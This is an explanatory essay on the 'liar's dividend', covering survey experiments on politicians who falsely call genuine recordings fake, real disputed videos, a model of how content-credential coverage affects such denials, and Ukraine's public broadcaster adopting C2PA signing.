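When people know that anyone can fake a video, a person caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit to the liar the "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. Liberty Nation, an opinion site, quotes their prediction that people who have grown sceptical will be "primed to doubt" genuine recordings. The liar only needs the audience to find a fake plausible, so convincing fakes and public warnings about fakes both help people who lie about real recordings.

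Content credentials could shrink the liar's dividend, because a signed recording is harder to disown. They could also enlarge it, because a liar can cite a missing credential as a reason to doubt a real recording.

### Testing whether denial works

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran the first experiments on such denials, using five online surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each person read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. All four were out of office. Participants then saw either a response the researchers had written or no response.

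The researchers wrote two kinds of false denial. One suggests that nobody can tell what is true any more. They based it on remarks such as those of Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos". The other aims to rally supporters by blaming opponents. They modelled it on the response of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day event.

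Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each denial raised the combined score, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing. It covers the February 2021 survey and its exact repeat in November 2022.

| How people learned of the scandal | Kind of denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 |
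| Text | Rallying | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video | Uncertainty | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video | Rallying | No significant gain | +0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 is larger than it looks. In the 2021 survey, 44 per cent of people who read the text and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a denial. Denials also raised support among people from the other party. Across the text surveys, rallying raised support by 0.28 among the politician's own party and by 0.17 among opponents.

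The texts were transcripts of the videos, so participants judged the same words in both cases. But the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a politician denying a text only had to call the story false, while one denying a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the one denial that worked against video. It was tested just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. The two surveys also recruited participants through different companies.

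A third survey compared claims of fakery with other replies. They worked better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations. Their advantage over a plain denial was 0.06, which could easily have been due to chance. Part of the dividend may therefore come from denial itself, which helped politicians long before deepfakes.

The evidence that denials reduce belief is mixed. The last survey asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44 per cent of people who saw no response believed so, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who saw one of the two denials. Earlier surveys used a vaguer question and found no significant difference between denial and silence. None of the surveys that compared the two found that denial reduced trust in the media.

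Fact-checking removed the gain in support from the uncertainty denial in the one survey that tried it. People who saw the denial followed by a statement rejecting it supported the politician no more than if the politician had stayed silent. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the denial had raised support by only 0.08 in that survey, so the fact-check had little to remove.

### Newer evidence on video

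Schiff and colleagues found that denials mostly fail against video, but they collected their last data in November 2022, before most people could make synthetic video themselves. A later experiment contradicts their finding.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a study conducted in early 2024 with 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with the claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an invented apology or an invented statement that the video was a deepfake. The researchers chose American politicians so that few participants would know the clips. In the earlier surveys, people already half knew some of the scandals, and this familiarity may have kept them from doubting the videos.

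Falsely claiming that the video was a deepfake worked better than apologizing. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

The gap overstates the dividend because the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. An apology for being drunk at work admits the offence, and that must account for some of the difference. This is consistent with the researchers' own analysis, in which only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings came through the belief that the video was fake. For one of the two clips, however, people who had read the politician's apology were on average still unsure whether the video was real, even though he had apparently admitted that it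 was. They rated it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided.

Other work suggests that this doubt is common. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), participants correctly identified 83.9 per cent of real images and took the rest for fakes. The experiment found no evidence that lessons in spotting deepfakes made people more suspicious of real images, but the result was too imprecise to rule this out. Lenz, a site that collects research summaries, quotes a March 2026 MIT Media Lab study in which people reported more doubt after watching realistic AI videos, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed that the videos were AI-made.

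People also judge whether something is fake by whom it hurts. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions in Sudan to a fabricated recording, posted on Twitter in March 2024, in which the army chief, General al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most people distrusted it, mainly because it clashed with their politics and not because they had noticed signs of AI. The same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording. Liars whose supporters judge evidence this way can dismiss genuine recordings without relying much on technology.

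### What settled real cases

In September 2025 a clip of dark objects falling from a White House window spread widely after an Instagram account posted it. Officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, according to Fortune (2025). Hours later President Trump said it was probably AI and added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Newsday, 2025). Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, examined the clip and found no digital watermark, but this is only weak evidence that it was real because many AI tools leave no watermark. The better evidence is that the president's own staff had already treated the video as real, as TIME's *Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably A.I.'* points out.

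The same week, Trump posted a video of a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean that killed 11 people. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was made with AI. An initial check with a manipulation-detection tool found no sign of tampering, though Reuters was still verifying the footage, according to a Reuters report reproduced by Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war.

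People settled that case too. Relatives and neighbours in the fishing village of San Juan de Unare named the dead in social media posts that Airwars records. The following week Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said on state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. Atlas News reported that he called the strike an "illegal massacre". By condemning the killings, his government made it hard to maintain that they hadn't happened.

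A capture credential would have helped more with the window video than with the boat video. If the phone that filmed the window had signed the clip, and Instagram had kept the credential, anyone could have checked that a real device recorded it, without needing the White House to confirm it. The boat video's signature would have come from the American military's equipment, and a government that thinks the Americans invented the video would not trust their signature either.

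Doubt about a video can do harm even when the video shows no wrongdoing. Schiff and colleagues recount that in Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed coup. The *Liar's dividend* article on Kris Yotam's wiki describes how so many AI videos circulated during the 2026 Iran war that people mistook a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake. A leader in that position wants to be believed, so a provenance signature would help him as much as it would help a witness against him.

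### The liar's choice as coverage rises

A politician who denies a genuine and damaging recording might gain 10 points of support if the audience believes the denial and lose 4 if it doesn't, because the politician then looks dishonest as well. In this example, denial raises support on average when the chance that the audience believes it is above 4 in 14, or 28.6 per cent.

Suppose also that 100 in every 1,000 damaging recordings are fake and that no fake has a capture credential. If an audience reasons correctly, its confidence in a denial of an unsigned recording will equal the share of unsigned recordings that are fake. That share rises with coverage, as in the earlier calculations for the picture editor.

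| Coverage | Genuine recordings without a credential, out of 900 | Chance that the audience believes a denial | Average gain from denying one | Total gain to liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 10.1% | −2.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 450 | 18.2% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 180 | 35.7% | +1.0 | 180 |
| 90% | 90 | 52.6% | +3.4 | 303 |
| 99% | 9 | 91.7% | +8.8 | 80 |

At low coverage, credentials hardly affect people who have unsigned recordings, but they strongly protect the few who have signed ones. A valid credential is strong evidence at any level of coverage, as long as forged credentials stay much rarer than genuine ones, so denying a signed recording is likely to fail. A flaw like the one in Nikon's camera would let liars say that the signature proves nothing.

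At 50 per cent coverage, half of genuine recordings are safe from denial, and the rest are a little easier to deny than before. Under these assumptions, lying about the rest becomes worthwhile only at about 72 per cent coverage.

Above that, the number of unsigned genuine recordings keeps falling, but each becomes much easier to deny. The total gain to liars therefore rises until coverage reaches about 90 per cent, and disappears only when nearly everything is signed. If a liar lost 1 point for a failed denial instead of 4, which may be more realistic for a politician with loyal supporters, lying would bring a net gain at every level of coverage. The total gain would rise from 90 with no credentials to a peak of about 540 near 74 per cent coverage.

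The table leaves out a benefit to people whose faces appear in fakes. They can also say "this has no credential", and at 90 per cent coverage a careful audience would believe them about half the time instead of one time in ten. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people who truthfully call a video fake may struggle to persuade anyone. High coverage would give them evidence to cite, though liars could make the same argument.

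Real audiences are also less alert than those in the model, since most people overlook a missing label. But a liar has a strong incentive to point it out. A press office can easily ask, "If this were real, where is the signature?", which turns the missing label into an active warning that people do notice.

Schiff and colleagues found the largest dividend against written reports, where credentials are least useful. A newspaper that describes what a politician said in a private meeting may have no recording to sign. If it has video, publishing it probably does more to counter a denial than signing it. A signature also does nothing about excuses that accept the recording as genuine, such as claims that the clip lacks context or that the scene was a set-up.

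### Who pays for a missing credential

Viewers who distrust unsigned recordings will doubt some genuine ones, and these come disproportionately from people who can't sign or who have turned signing off. Suppose that 850 of the 900 genuine recordings come from people with recent phones, 98 per cent of whose files arrive signed. The other 50 come from people who can't or don't sign. Overall coverage is then 92.6 per cent, and a viewer who sees no credential should put the chance of a fake at 60 per cent. The 50 recordings are under 6 per cent of the genuine ones but about three quarters of the genuine ones the viewer will doubt.

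Some of those people have old phones, and their footage may already be at a disadvantage. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found in a series of studies that distortions in a video can make it less credible. A shaky, heavily compressed clip from a cheap phone could therefore lose credibility for both its quality and its missing provenance record.

Others, such as a protester filming the police or a worker filming an employer, have good phones but also good reasons to stay unidentified. As signing becomes normal, anyone who wants to discredit them can point to the missing signature. Those with the most to lose from signing may also have the most important recordings.

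The human rights group WITNESS raised these problems in 2019, before C2PA existed, in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, a report on fourteen dilemmas facing any system for authenticating media. WITNESS warned, among other things, that people with older devices might be left behind, that the tools could be used for surveillance, and that a tick that worked too well might lead viewers to dismiss media without one.

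C2PA accepts part of the criticism. According to Kaye and Dixon, its own harms modelling lists loss of control over personal information and "enforced suppression of speech" as possible results of the standard. A government could, for instance, require websites to carry only content with a named author, and a standard format for naming authors would make that rule easier to enforce. C2PA's specification asks that creators be able to opt in and allows them to redact sensitive details, but Kaye and Dixon warn that actual products could override these protections.

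The opt-in principle makes it harder to raise coverage. Signing by default raises coverage much faster, but it makes a missing signature look more like a deliberate choice.

### Signing without a name, and checking without a signature

One reply to these worries is that a signed photo needn't identify anybody, as with Google's Pixel 10 and Apple's reference images. If witnesses trusted such designs, fewer would have reason to turn off signing.

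That trust would have limits. A time and a place can identify a photographer when only three people were in the street, even if the file doesn't include a name. Some owners won't understand or believe a promise of anonymity, and someone at risk of prison may reasonably decide not to rely on it. An anonymous signature also doesn't help people whose phones can't sign.

A witness can avoid publishing the capture credential by giving the signed original to a newsroom or a human rights group. The organisation can check the credential in private, then use the IPTC's clean slate method to publish the recording under its own signature. The public has to trust the organisation, but a liar has to accuse the organisation of forgery rather than an unknown person with a phone. The method fails if the witness doesn't know a newsroom or human rights group, or if every newsroom nearby belongs to the government.

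The other reply is independent verification, which works without any signature. Investigators match buildings and shadows to a place and time, look for other recordings of the same event, and talk to people who were there. The villagers of San Juan de Unare supplied evidence of this kind by naming the dead, which no credential could have done. Judges and editors who treat a missing credential as a reason to investigate, rather than as proof of fakery, would avoid wrongly dismissing most honest witnesses.

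Verifying a recording takes longer than denying it, and a liar may need doubt to last only until an election or a news cycle ends. In Schiff and colleagues' survey, the fact-check came immediately after the denial, which is the best possible case for fact-checking. A signed recording can be checked in seconds, so its main advantage over an investigation is speed.

### Why Ukraine's public broadcaster began signing

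Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, faces all of these pressures and has adopted credentials. It launched a beta version on its website in 2026, starting with photos, and plans to add audio and video. Readers who open the "cr" mark can see where a picture came from and how it was edited.

Suspilne gives the war as a main reason for its provenance project. The broadcaster wants audiences to distinguish its own material from synthetic material, because AI can quickly produce realistic images and manipulated content serves as disinformation. Its staff also describe the project as a way to protect the daily work of production teams. Tim Murphy, an engineer who supported the project, became interested in the problem while watching newsrooms check videos from the invasion by hand.

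小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports on a provenance summit in Tokyo on 13 October and sees a wider change behind such decisions. He argues that people once expected signatures to help expose fakes, but now that AI output looks real, the task is to work out how to sign what is genuine. That fits the low-coverage row of the table, where only signed recordings gain any protection.

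Outside help made the project affordable. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two signing cameras and for services to transfer and process photos securely, with support from the British Foreign Office, according to CEETV (2026). SSL.com supplied the certificates for free. Two cameras are too few for a national broadcaster with a network of local channels, so most of its signed pictures probably carry only Suspilne's own statement of where they came from, without a capture credential.

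Suspilne signs its content as an organisation, which suits a broadcaster whose staff could be in danger. Russian-backed forces seized its premises in Donetsk, Luhansk and Crimea in 2014. In CEETV's *Ukrainian pubcaster shares its wartime safety protocol* (2025), Suspilne's head of safety describes how careful it has been since the full-scale invasion with documents that could identify staff. A credential containing a photographer's name would be such a document, and it would be in every copy that kept its metadata.

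BBC Media Action also mentions compliance with the EU's AI Act as a benefit. That reason is weaker, because the Act's marking rule does not cover genuine news pictures.

The signature helps Suspilne rebut forgeries in its name. If a fake bulletin circulates with its logo, the broadcaster can point to its signed originals. Once it signs everything, it can also point to the fake's missing signature. The signature is less useful against an enemy who accepts that Suspilne published a picture but claims that it staged the scene. It also does nothing yet for a resident of a front-line town who films a strike on an old phone, unless Suspilne's journalists receive the video, check it, and sign it as the broadcaster.
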